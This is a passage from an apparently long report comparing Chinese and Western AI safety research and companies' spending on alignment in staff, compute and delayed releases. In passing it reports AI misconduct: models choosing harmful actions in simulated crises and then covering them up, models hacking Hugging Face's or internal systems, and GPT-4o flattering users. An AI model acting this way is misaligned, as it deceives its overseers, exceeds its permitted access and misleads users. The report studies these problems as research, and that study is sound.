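| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% | Some tests, counted as evaluations |
| Unlearning | 3% | Several groups, counted as alignment |
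| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | Several papers, under alignment and robustness |
| Watermarking and deepfake detection | Not counted | Many papers |

The categories match poorly in several places. Delaney and colleagues left out watermarking and deepfake detection because they considered only how developers can make the AI system itself safe. Concordia AI included models built for scientific research, so it counted work on chemistry and proteins that a survey of three chatbot developers would mostly miss. The researchers covered also differ, since most of the Chinese groups are in universities.

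The clearest contrast in the table is China's shortage of interpretability research in 2024, which was probably real. It could reflect a difference between companies and universities more than one between countries, but worldwide conference data make that less likely. Of the 2,328 frontier safety papers in the count of three machine-learning conferences, most of them from outside the specialised safety organisations, 657 (28%) were on interpretability, more than on any other topic. Alignment training came next with 457. Universities elsewhere evidently do a lot of interpretability research. The shortage is probably smaller than it looks, though, because the conference data include studies of small models.

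*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, dating from January 2020 to March 2025, from five American AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. Just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial advice. Given these gaps, Western and Chinese research cannot be contrasted as one covering every kind of harm and the other serving only the state's concerns.

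Delaney and colleagues point out that training from human feedback comes first partly because it is commercially useful. They expected the companies to have little incentive to work on the safety of interacting AI systems, designs that are safe from the outset, or model organisms. Progress on these topics would probably depend on governments, charities and universities.

Western nonprofits have taken on some of the work that companies neglected. Apollo Research specialises in studying deception, FAR.AI tests how well models resist jailbreaks, and Redwood Research works on AI control, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. Each topic's share of nonprofit research is hard to estimate because paper counts miss much of their work.

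### Bias and language models

Research on unfair bias can be compared more directly, because a single team has classified papers from both countries. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias and sorted them into five fields. American authors contributed to 389 and Chinese authors to 60, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1, compared with 1.75 to 1 in ETO's broad count of safety research. ETO's count includes work on bias, so fairness research probably accounts for some of the American lead there.

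The Chinese share also varies greatly between fields.

| Field | Papers | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 55.4% | 1.5% |
| Health and clinical AI | 115 | 45.7% | 4.0% |
| Language models | 151 | Largest of any country | 19.1% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | Largest of any country | 19.1% |

China's 1.5% share of general fairness research would be only about five papers. That field supplies the definitions and benchmarks for the others, so Chinese researchers have had little part in deciding what counts as fair. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that China's work leans toward technical and generative AI. Their figures may understate Chinese research because they searched international databases such as Scopus and IEEE Xplore, along with the proceedings of one fairness conference. But this choice of sources would not easily explain why China's share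 is more than ten times as high for language models as for general fairness, since both figures came from the same search.

Other differences in safety research may reflect what each country's AI researchers already work on. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grouped papers on language models from 77 computer science conferences by topic and compared the ten most common topics in each leading country. Reasoning, hallucination and efficient ways of adapting models were prominent in both the United States and China. American researchers put more emphasis on applications and prompting, and Chinese researchers on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The analysis covers all language-model research, so it is not direct evidence about safety research, but it is consistent with the number of Chinese safety papers on systems that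 process images, including the robotics work described below.

### The 45-degree line and R²AI

The best-known organising idea in Chinese AI safety is that safety should rise in step with capability, which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed in a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, a developer that keeps the two in balance moves along a 45-degree line. A model that becomes much more capable without becoming safer falls below the line. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese models are currently below it, and people in the field in China do not much dispute this.

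The line is useful for stating a priority but hard to apply as a rule. Neither capability nor safety has a natural unit, so the line's angle depends on how each axis is scaled. Someone must first decide, for instance, how much better a model should be at refusing dangerous requests once it can write twice as much working code. Western companies' safety frameworks avoid this problem by naming specific dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires, although they cover only the dangers the companies anticipated. The 45-degree line also doesn't specify whether a developer whose model has fallen below it should slow down or spend more on safety.

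Concordia AI reported that Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in January 2025, compared AI development to driving on a highway, where drivers need reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence. On this view, safety is a condition for faster progress, so safety work is easier to defend in a country that is trying to catch up.

Shanghai AI Lab has applied the principle in its research. Its SafeWork-R1 paper, from July 2025, is about developing safety and intelligence together. R²AI, a position paper from September 2025 with Zhou as last author, proposes a general design for AI that can withstand known threats ("resistant") and cope with unforeseen ones ("resilient"). The paper takes biological immunity as its model. Developers would keep exposing a system to simulated attacks and use the results to improve its defences, so safety training would continue for as long as the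 system's abilities and surroundings kept changing.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the Western agenda that R²AI cites, aims for a mathematical assurance that a system will stay within a specification, given a model of the world it acts in. R²AI relies more on continual adaptation, which is more practical where nobody can write a complete specification. But it gives a weaker assurance, because a system that has survived every simulated attack may still fail against a new one.

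### Agents and robots

Chinese institutions have named agents and robots as priorities for safety research. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to advance frontier safety research, particularly on agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world).

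AI agents became a national concern in China in early 2026, when the agent OpenClaw spread quickly there and several government bodies warned about its security. AI Safety in China reported that, within weeks, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework covering each stage of the agent's operation, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing it. Much of this was ordinary cybersecurity, dealing with malicious plug-ins and leaked data, but the warnings also covered agents that misread what their users want, which is close to an alignment problem.

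The evidence that Chinese researchers place special emphasis on robots is weaker. Labenz describes them as more focused on robotics than American researchers, and the companies' commitments support this. But Xia and colleagues suggest that American language-model researchers are particularly interested in robotics, while Chinese ones are particularly interested in systems that combine text with images. The two impressions are compatible because robot safety research draws on both subjects, but no count shows that China publishes more of it.

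Two Chinese papers illustrate this research. Both study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) showed that small disturbances to the input data could make such models fail. In *STRONG-VLA* (April 2026), the same group tested a remedy that split training into two stages, first teaching the model to tolerate disturbed inputs and then fine-tuning it for its tasks. The second stage might have undone the first, but the group found that the robustness largely lasted. Cognitive Revolution considers the closest Western counterpart to be the many American studies that find a weakness in a model and then partly fix it.

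### Supervising more capable systems

A central topic in Western research is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Training from human feedback depends on people recognising good answers. If a model writes a proof that its human judges cannot follow, they may reward an error that looks convincing.

Delaney and colleagues describe several Western proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue against each other and a human decides which is right, on the theory that a flaw is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, which is whether a strong model supervised by a weaker one can learn to outperform it. The weak model stood in for humans supervising a superhuman system.

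Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy combined these two ideas in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (January 2025). Two strong models debate a question, and a weak model learns from their arguments how to judge it. The weak model then provides the feedback used to train a strong model. According to Concordia AI, the debates made the weak model a better supervisor, and the gain was greatest when several small models judged together. The research question and both main techniques came from the West, but combining the techniques was a real contribution.

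*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (March 2025), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, describes a method in which people judge a criticism of an answer instead of the answer itself. If the criticism is also too hard to judge, they assess a criticism of the criticism, and so on. In the experiments, people often found this easier than judging the original answer, and they were more accurate. Current AI models, however, struggled to criticise their own work in this way. The results therefore support the human part of the method more than the part AI would have to perform, which is the part that would matter for a superhuman system. The closest Western counterpart is again debate, which also replaces a hard judgement with an easier one.

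### Looking inside models

One reason to study interpretability is that tests may not show why a model behaves well. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has only learned which answers its trainers reward could give the same replies until an unusual situation arises.

The Chinese paper *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (March 2026) argues that existing alignment methods often neglect the difference between a model's outward compliance and its internal representations, which leaves the model open to rare but serious failures. Cognitive Revolution considers this closest to arguments long familiar on LessWrong, the online forum where much Western discussion of AI risk began. The paper raises the same concern in more academic language.

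*SafeSeek*, from the same month, proposes a single method for finding many kinds of "safety circuits", the parts of a model responsible for behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. According to the paper, existing search methods rely on rules of thumb and on measures designed for one kind of behaviour, so they may fail on another. The comparable Western work is the leading companies' interpretability research.

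*Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (January 2025), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, shows how such findings can be used to build a practical safeguard. It studied attention heads, the components that determine which parts of its input a model draws on, and found that certain heads in vision-language models reacted differently to unsafe prompts. The researchers used these heads' signals to build a simple detector that flags a malicious prompt before the model begins to answer. Concordia AI reports that the detector cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%, while the models remained useful for normal requests. Tests on known attacks favour any detector, though, because real attackers can adapt to it.

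Knowledge of a model's internals can also help to remove dangerous information. Older unlearning methods train a model to do badly on unwanted material, which may suppress the knowledge without deleting it. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua instead changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents what it is processing. In the simplest version of such a method, *h* is the hidden state and *v* is a direction of length one that carries the unwanted information. The projection replaces *h* with

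*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

This removes everything in *h* that lies along *v*. Two states that differed only along *v* become identical, so later calculations on *h*′ give the same result for both. The team tested its method on school science subjects and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the method worked better than the alternatives and that retraining could not recover the information. The claim about retraining needs some caution, because a projection erases what the model already represents but does not by itself prevent the model from learning the same facts again from new data.

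The nearest Western work is GRAM, a method that the American company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026. It confines dangerous knowledge to identifiable parts of a model during training, so that a developer can leave those parts out of an open-weight release. Labenz saw a Chinese group present almost the same idea at an event around the World AI Conference that month. On a slide, the group promised to isolate hazardous abilities in particular "experts", the specialised sub-networks of some large models, and to switch them off. Labenz could not find a published version, so it is unclear how well the Chinese method works.

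### Testing for deception

Western researchers, especially at Apollo Research, also test whether models deceive people. They usually place a model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal and observe what it does. Only 34 of the 2,328 conference papers were mainly about deception and scheming, but the topic gets disproportionate attention.

The Chinese study *Nuclear Deployed* (March 2025) is similar but has higher stakes. Its contributors, who include researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested whether AI agents would take catastrophic actions in simulated crises, such as wars and pandemics, without being told to cause harm. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Concordia AI reports that many of the models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up, and that models that were better at reasoning often did so more.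 With so many simulations, the finding is unlikely to rest on a few odd replies. However, a model might act differently with real weapons, since it may treat an invented crisis as a story.

### Do Chinese researchers follow Western agendas?

Chinese papers on scalable oversight largely build on earlier Western techniques. Microsoft Research Asia's library of guidelines was also meant to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. Western researchers extend one another's work in the same way.

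Labenz goes further, saying one could find an American counterpart for practically every Chinese paper he mentions. He suspects that people shown only the titles could not tell which country a paper came from. This is suggestive, but he chose the titles himself and says he has not studied some of the papers closely. He was also looking at Concordia AI's database, whose categories in 2024 drew on the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. A database of papers selected for their relevance to frontier risks, as Western researchers largely defined them, will contain papers that look familiar to a Western reader.

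Similar research in China and the West does not prove that one side imitated the other. Chinese and Western developers build the same kinds of models with much the same methods, so they run into the same failures. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found that a Shanghai AI Lab study of about 20 Chinese and Western models resembled Western studies in both its subjects and its results. If the risks are real properties of the models, studies of them should produce similar results. Timing is sometimes evidence against imitation too, since Chinese and Western groups were testing at roughly the same time whether AI systems can copy themselves. The work on hazardous experts is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because an earlier version of the Western method had been public since 2024.

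Chinese researchers took up some safety problems without following the leading Western companies. They had published several papers on the safety of interacting agents by May 2024, when Delaney and colleagues could find none from the three companies, though other Western researchers may have been working on the subject. Chinese researchers have also worked steadily on the safety of AI models for science. A Zhejiang University team used a database of harmful and harmless proteins to train protein-design models to avoid dangerous outputs. *SafeProtein*, a benchmark built from 429 known toxins and viral proteins, found that safety measures in widely used models failed in up to 70% of attempts. That paper is not purely Chinese work, because researchers at Stanford and Princeton helped to write it.

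The most distinctively Chinese research concerns compliance with Chinese law and values, but it has not led to a distinctively Chinese theory of alignment. Labenz repeatedly asked researchers whether anyone was trying to base an AI system's character on Confucian thought, much as Anthropic's constitution describes a character for Claude, and found no one who was. One professor explained that his generation were engineers who had never studied philosophy. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese researchers generally would rather have a model follow clear rules and obey reliably than train it to have good character, a choice that Western researchers still debate.

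Chinese scientists now also help set the international research agenda. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of shared research priorities that followed a meeting of scientists in May 2026. Five of the 14 members of the statement's steering committee work at Chinese organisations, including Zhou Bowen and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Western researchers posed many of the field's founding questions, and much Chinese work still starts from them, but in newer research on agents, robots and scientific models, Chinese and Western researchers seem to be working more in parallel on the same problems.

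## What companies spend on alignment in money, staff and computing power

Papers show only part of corporate alignment investment, the resources a company devotes to aligning its models. These can include money, full-time staff, computing power, and time, when a company delays a model to make it safer. A company can invest heavily in one of these and little in another. For example, it could hire fifty alignment researchers but give them too few chips to experiment on its largest models. A company with a tiny team could hold back a finished model for two months and lose more revenue than the fifty researchers would have cost.

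No company in China or the West appears to publish an alignment budget. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its 2026 index, but its questions on safety teams covered staff, not spending. Anthropic came closest to disclosing its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a public share offering. Press accounts of the filing give the company's revenue, personnel costs and computing costs, but no separate figure for safety. Such a figure would be hard to calculate because training from human feedback also improves the product, so a company would have to decide how much of the cost to count as alignment.

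### Safety staff at Western companies

FLI asked each company to name the teams that mainly do technical safety research and to estimate their full-time technical staff, counting each person once. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research, such as interpretability. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and only Z.ai gave a staff number.

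OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming. Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-team and safeguards teams and said it had others. Meta named two teams, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and one for AI security. Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank. These lists show which subjects each company has assigned to staff, but not how many people work on them. xAI did not return the survey, and FLI found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

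In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, about 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

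The 3.4% is a share of the whole workforce, including salespeople, lawyers and office managers, so safety's share of the research staff must be higher. Mentat also points out that the estimate does not define safety work, and the figure depends heavily on the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only people working full time on technical safety research and found 604 worldwide, including 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. It inferred these numbers largely from what the companies publish, so it probably missed people. Still, a year of hiring is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 15 and 200 at OpenAI. The larger number presumably includes many people who build safeguards, test products or write policy.

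Reorganisations make the counts even less stable. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the changes at OpenAI. The company set up a "mission alignment" group in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026, moving its six members to research and product teams. Johannes Heidecke, one of the two leaders OpenAI had named in its survey answer, left in July 2026, the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years. The safety staff now report to the other leader, Mia Glaese, as vice president for research and safety. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the change would bring safety into decisions about models earlier. If he is right, safety work could increase even as the number of people in separate safety teams falls, but otherwise the change would hide a cut in safety work.

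### From a team size to a sum of money

A team's size can give a rough idea of its cost. OpenAI is a good example because it has two very different headcounts. It does not publish what a safety researcher costs, but Anthropic's average cost per employee can be used instead because the two companies compete for the same people.

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in one quarter. That is about $323,000 per person, or $1.29 million a year. Roughly $1.1 billion of the total was stock, which dilutes existing shareholders rather than using the company's cash. Without the stock, the average falls to about $460,000 a year. Multiplying each yearly average by each headcount for OpenAI's safety staff gives four estimates of what those staff cost.

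| Who counts as safety staff at OpenAI | Number | Yearly cost without stock | Yearly cost with stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 | $7 million | $19 million |
| Everyone working full time on safety | 200 | $92 million | $258 million |

The highest estimate is about 37 times the lowest. Including stock changes the estimate by a factor of less than three, while the definition of safety staff changes it by a factor of thirteen. Better salary data would therefore help much less than an agreed definition.

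The average could be too high or too low. Researchers probably earn more than the average employee, which would raise every estimate in the table, but OpenAI may pay less than Anthropic in stock. The table also leaves out computing power, which may well cost more than the staff.

### Computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for alignment. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, left for Anthropic. According to 苗, Leike said OpenAI had neglected safety for years and given its computing power and resources to the product teams.

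The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would buy later. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would multiply by 27 in three years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the 2026 amount. Alignment's share of OpenAI's computing power would therefore have shrunk even if the company had kept its pledge in full.

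Anthropic has since published a figure for how much computing power it actually uses for safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly disclose how they allocate computing power, how much research AI does and how well people oversee it.

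Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), it also warns that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power. A researcher who spends a month working out why a debate between two models could mislead its judge may use very little computing power. But some of the 6% may not be research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as computing power for safety monitoring. Anthropic screens every action of some 30,000 AI agents that work on its main internal platform, which is a sensible precaution but mostly an operating cost.

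One week may not be typical either. Training a large model uses so much computing power that the safety share drops, even if the safety teams carry on as before. Regular figures would largely solve this problem, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that goes on serving customers, so converting safety's 6% into money requires an assumption about research's share of the total. If research takes 25%, safety's portion comes to about $150 million a quarter, or $600 million a year, compared with $240 million a year if research takes 10%.

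Even the lower figure is slightly more than Anthropic's safety staff could plausibly cost. Olson's estimate leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, and if all of them worked at Anthropic, they would cost about $220 million a year including stock. Counting staff may therefore miss more than half of what a leading company invests, and it will probably miss more each year because AI agents now do research that would once have required hiring someone.

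No other company, Western or Chinese, seems to have published a comparable figure.

### Time given up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the same delay.

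A delayed release counts as investment if the company could have gone ahead, expected to lose something by waiting, and used the time to work on safety. Delays caused by late chips or a bug in the training code don't count, though a company can easily describe them as a sacrifice. On Amodei's account, the six weeks meet these conditions, but they count only partly as investment in alignment, because better security may keep thieves from stealing a model but doesn't change how the model behaves.

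A six-week delay in training a new model could be expensive for Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1.3 billion a week. If the model would raise revenue by 10% and its release is also delayed by six weeks, Anthropic would forgo nearly $800 million, several times the yearly cost of its safety staff. If the model would add only 1%, the loss would be below $80 million. Anthropic can also reduce the cost by using the idle chips for other research or for paying customers.

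Ghaffary reports that OpenAI also stopped some of its training in 2026, after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This pause is harder to count as spending on alignment. When a factory halts production after an accident, few people would call the lost output an investment in safety. The pause becomes an investment if OpenAI uses it to find out why the models hacked Hugging Face and to change how it trains them.

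Anthropic's motives are just as hard to determine. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety framework that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

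Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals. This is evidence that it is willing to pause alone for weeks, but not that it would hold back a model for a year while others released theirs.

Chinese companies may have delayed models for similar reasons without announcing it. Outsiders can see only the delay that the Chinese government imposes while it reviews public AI services.

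### What Chinese companies disclose

Z.ai, the only company to give FLI a number, is a small developer compared with OpenAI or Alibaba. It said that its Safety Center has ten or more technical staff and works only on immediate product safety, although FLI had invited companies to list longer-term research separately. Ten such staff would cost $1 million to $4 million a year if each cost $100,000 to $400,000, which is an assumption and not a reported figure. None of this spending would count under a definition that includes only longer-term alignment research.

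Counting Z.ai's safety staff as zero would probably be too low. The company also told FLI that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable, which it has not published because the field is changing so fast. It reported an emergency drill within the past year and a 24/7 duty roster. Someone must do this work, whether or not they belong to the Safety Center. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Z.ai also pays the internet company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before release, which adds nothing to Z.ai's own headcount.

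Alibaba did not return the survey. FLI says that one safety team works on the Qwen models and another belongs to Alibaba's general security organisation. The model team is much more likely to do alignment work, such as training Qwen to refuse dangerous requests. The security team may do some too, but it also has to protect Alibaba's large shopping and cloud business. FLI does not give the size of either team, so there is no basis for a spending estimate.

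ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reports that it has the same rank as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The department grew out of a data team that dates from 2023. Its reported tasks are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards for the data and checking its quality, so it does not appear to be a major commitment to safety. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

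Some data work is alignment work. Removing instructions for making nerve agents from the training data makes a model safer, as does adding good examples of an assistant admitting that it does not know something. But most data work is meant to make models more capable, so counting the whole department as safety investment would be a serious mistake. TechNode gives no staff numbers or budget for the department. The appointment of someone from platform responsibility suggests that the department's safety work may focus more on content, though this is a guess from one person's career.

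DeepSeek did not return the survey either, and FLI does not describe a safety team there. The company's reports of a model that attacked its internal systems show that someone investigates such behaviour, but they do not specify how many people do so or whether it is their main job. FLI's index does not cover Tencent or Ant Group, so there are no survey answers to compare with Z.ai's. Ant helped Tsinghua write a security framework for AI agents in early 2026, which suggests it invests something in this work, but the amount is unknown.

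Conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, described in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), suggest that Chinese developers spend little on safety research. Graylin found that the leading developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. They told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome, and the loss of human control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. This fits Z.ai's answer, but these are one visitor's impressions, and people lobbying for access to American chips have reasons to stress how stretched they are.

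### China's filing system

Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this rule covers most chatbots. ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings for AI products and algorithms, including 67 from Alibaba, ten from Huawei and three from DeepSeek.

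The company submits a safety assessment, usually of more than 100 pages, on the sources of its training data and its security measures. It needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords covering 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination, and must test the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The model must give acceptable answers and refuse the questions it should, without refusing too many ordinary ones. Review typically takes two to five months, but a company that fails may have to start again, which can extend the process to about a year.

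The paperwork for registering a generative AI service is cheap. A ChinaTalk writer posing as a student founder asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao for quotes, which ranged from about $2,000 to $11,000. At the top price, Alibaba's 67 registrations would have cost less than $750,000 in total. Some local governments give companies that complete a filing subsidies worth far more than the fee, so a few companies may make money on it.

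Testing and adjusting the model takes more work, and the company still has to do it when a vendor writes the documents. At one minute per answer, one person would need two to seven months of full-time work to go through the question bank once. Software can do much of the checking, but a model that fails has to be adjusted and tested again. This is a heavy burden for a five-person start-up, but at Alibaba or ByteDance it probably takes a small team, plus whatever they spend on moderating conversations once the service is running.

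### Does compliance count as alignment?

Money should count as alignment spending if it helps to reveal or change what the model itself is inclined to do, even if the company spends it to comply with the law. Research into whether models deceive people would be just as useful if a law required it.

Keyword lists and assessment reports neither change the model itself nor advance alignment research. A filter that blocks the words "Tiananmen Square", for example, leaves the underlying model unchanged. Training the model to decline the question is alignment in the technical sense, because the model comes to do what its developer intends, even if that intention comes from a censor. But this training is mostly a routine use of known methods and adds little to knowledge of unsolved problems such as scalable oversight.

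The tests fall somewhere in between. A team that can run 70,000 questions through a model and sort the answers could do the same with questions about biological weapons. However, ChinaTalk notes that regulators have rarely emphasised such risks or misalignment, and have done little when leading Chinese models scored badly on them. For now, most compliance spending in China is safety spending on a broad definition, but only a small part of it is alignment investment. It does give companies trained staff and testing systems that they could quickly turn to other risks if the rules changed.

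Like Chinese keyword lists, the work of Western trust-and-safety teams does not count as alignment. These teams enforce a company's rules on users and content, for example by closing fraudsters' accounts. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has stopped. This work protects people, but banning one fraudster does not change what the model would do for the next.

The comparison is closest for safeguards. Anthropic included its safeguards team when FLI asked about technical safety research. Classifiers that block dangerous requests are among the main products of such teams, and Z.ai's Safety Center builds them too. A count of alignment researchers should therefore include the staff who do this work at both companies, or exclude them at both as product safety staff. Anthropic's team also publishes research on safeguards, so a fair count would probably include some of its members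 and leave out others.

Some work is hard to classify as either alignment or ordinary operations. OpenAI told FLI that in 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the new version flattered users too much. This was a clear case of misalignment, since the model was optimizing for users' approval instead of helping them. Restoring the old version was ordinary operations work, while finding out how the training had rewarded flattery and preventing it from happening again was alignment work. The same staff may have done both in the same week, which is one reason a precise alignment budget may never exist.

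### Calls for a minimum share

Some Chinese experts want companies to commit to a minimum share for AI safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, has called for at least 10%. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang co-wrote along with Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, calls for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

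Safety's share is below 10% on most measures that outsiders can observe. Anthropic's 6% of research computing power would have to rise by two thirds to reach 10%, although its 12% for research done by AI is already above that level. At the four companies in Olson's estimate, a tenth of the workforce would be at least 1,100 people, about three times the 373 (3.4%) she counted, and a third would be nearly 3,700. However, neither proposal was about the whole workforce, and safety's share of research staff is surely higher than 3.4%.

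No Chinese company has published enough to make the same comparison. Ten people would be a tenth of a technical staff of 100, and Z.ai, which trains its own large models, almost certainly has more than 100, so it would very likely miss the target on staff. It would miss by more if only longer-term research counted. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have not disclosed a number needed for even a guess.

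A binding minimum would also tempt companies to relabel existing work. ByteDance could reach 10% by counting its data department, and an American company could do so by counting its content moderators. Anthropic's accounting rule would limit this somewhat, because it excludes work that serves safety and capability equally. A minimum share with that rule attached would be harder to meet, but it would be a much better measure of what a company was willing to give up.

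## What companies publish about safety research and testing

Companies disclose little about their spending on safety, so outsiders mostly judge their investment by what the companies publish. Research papers and test results are good evidence that a company paid for the work, but a company can do the work and keep it private.

A lack of safety publications is stronger evidence that a company does no safety research if companies that do such research usually publish it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely as not to do serious safety research. If 90% of the companies that do such research publish some of it, finding no publications lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. If only 40% publish, the probability falls only to about 38%. These rates are invented, but the lower one is probably more realistic for China, where, as Colville notes, many developers withhold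 details of their internal safety tests. Some may also follow AI safety more closely than their publications suggest. Cognitive Revolution reports that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and files a report on it.

### Research papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) ranks companies by the number of safety articles with at least one author who works there, using the same broad definition as for countries. The table lists ETO's top ten companies alongside a much narrower count by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which covers nine companies and includes only research relevant to extreme risks.

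| Company | Safety articles, broad definition, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Extreme-risk papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 40 (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | Not covered |
| IBM | 241 | 45 | Not covered |
| Amazon | 194 | 59 | Not covered |
| Tencent | 162 | 73.6 | Not covered |
| Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 | 4 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 | 9 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | 59.6 | Not covered |
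| Nvidia | 83 | 61.2 | Not covered |
| Baidu | 76 | 63.1 | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Outside the top ten | – | 46 |
| OpenAI | Outside the top ten | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Mistral | Outside the top ten | – | 0 each |

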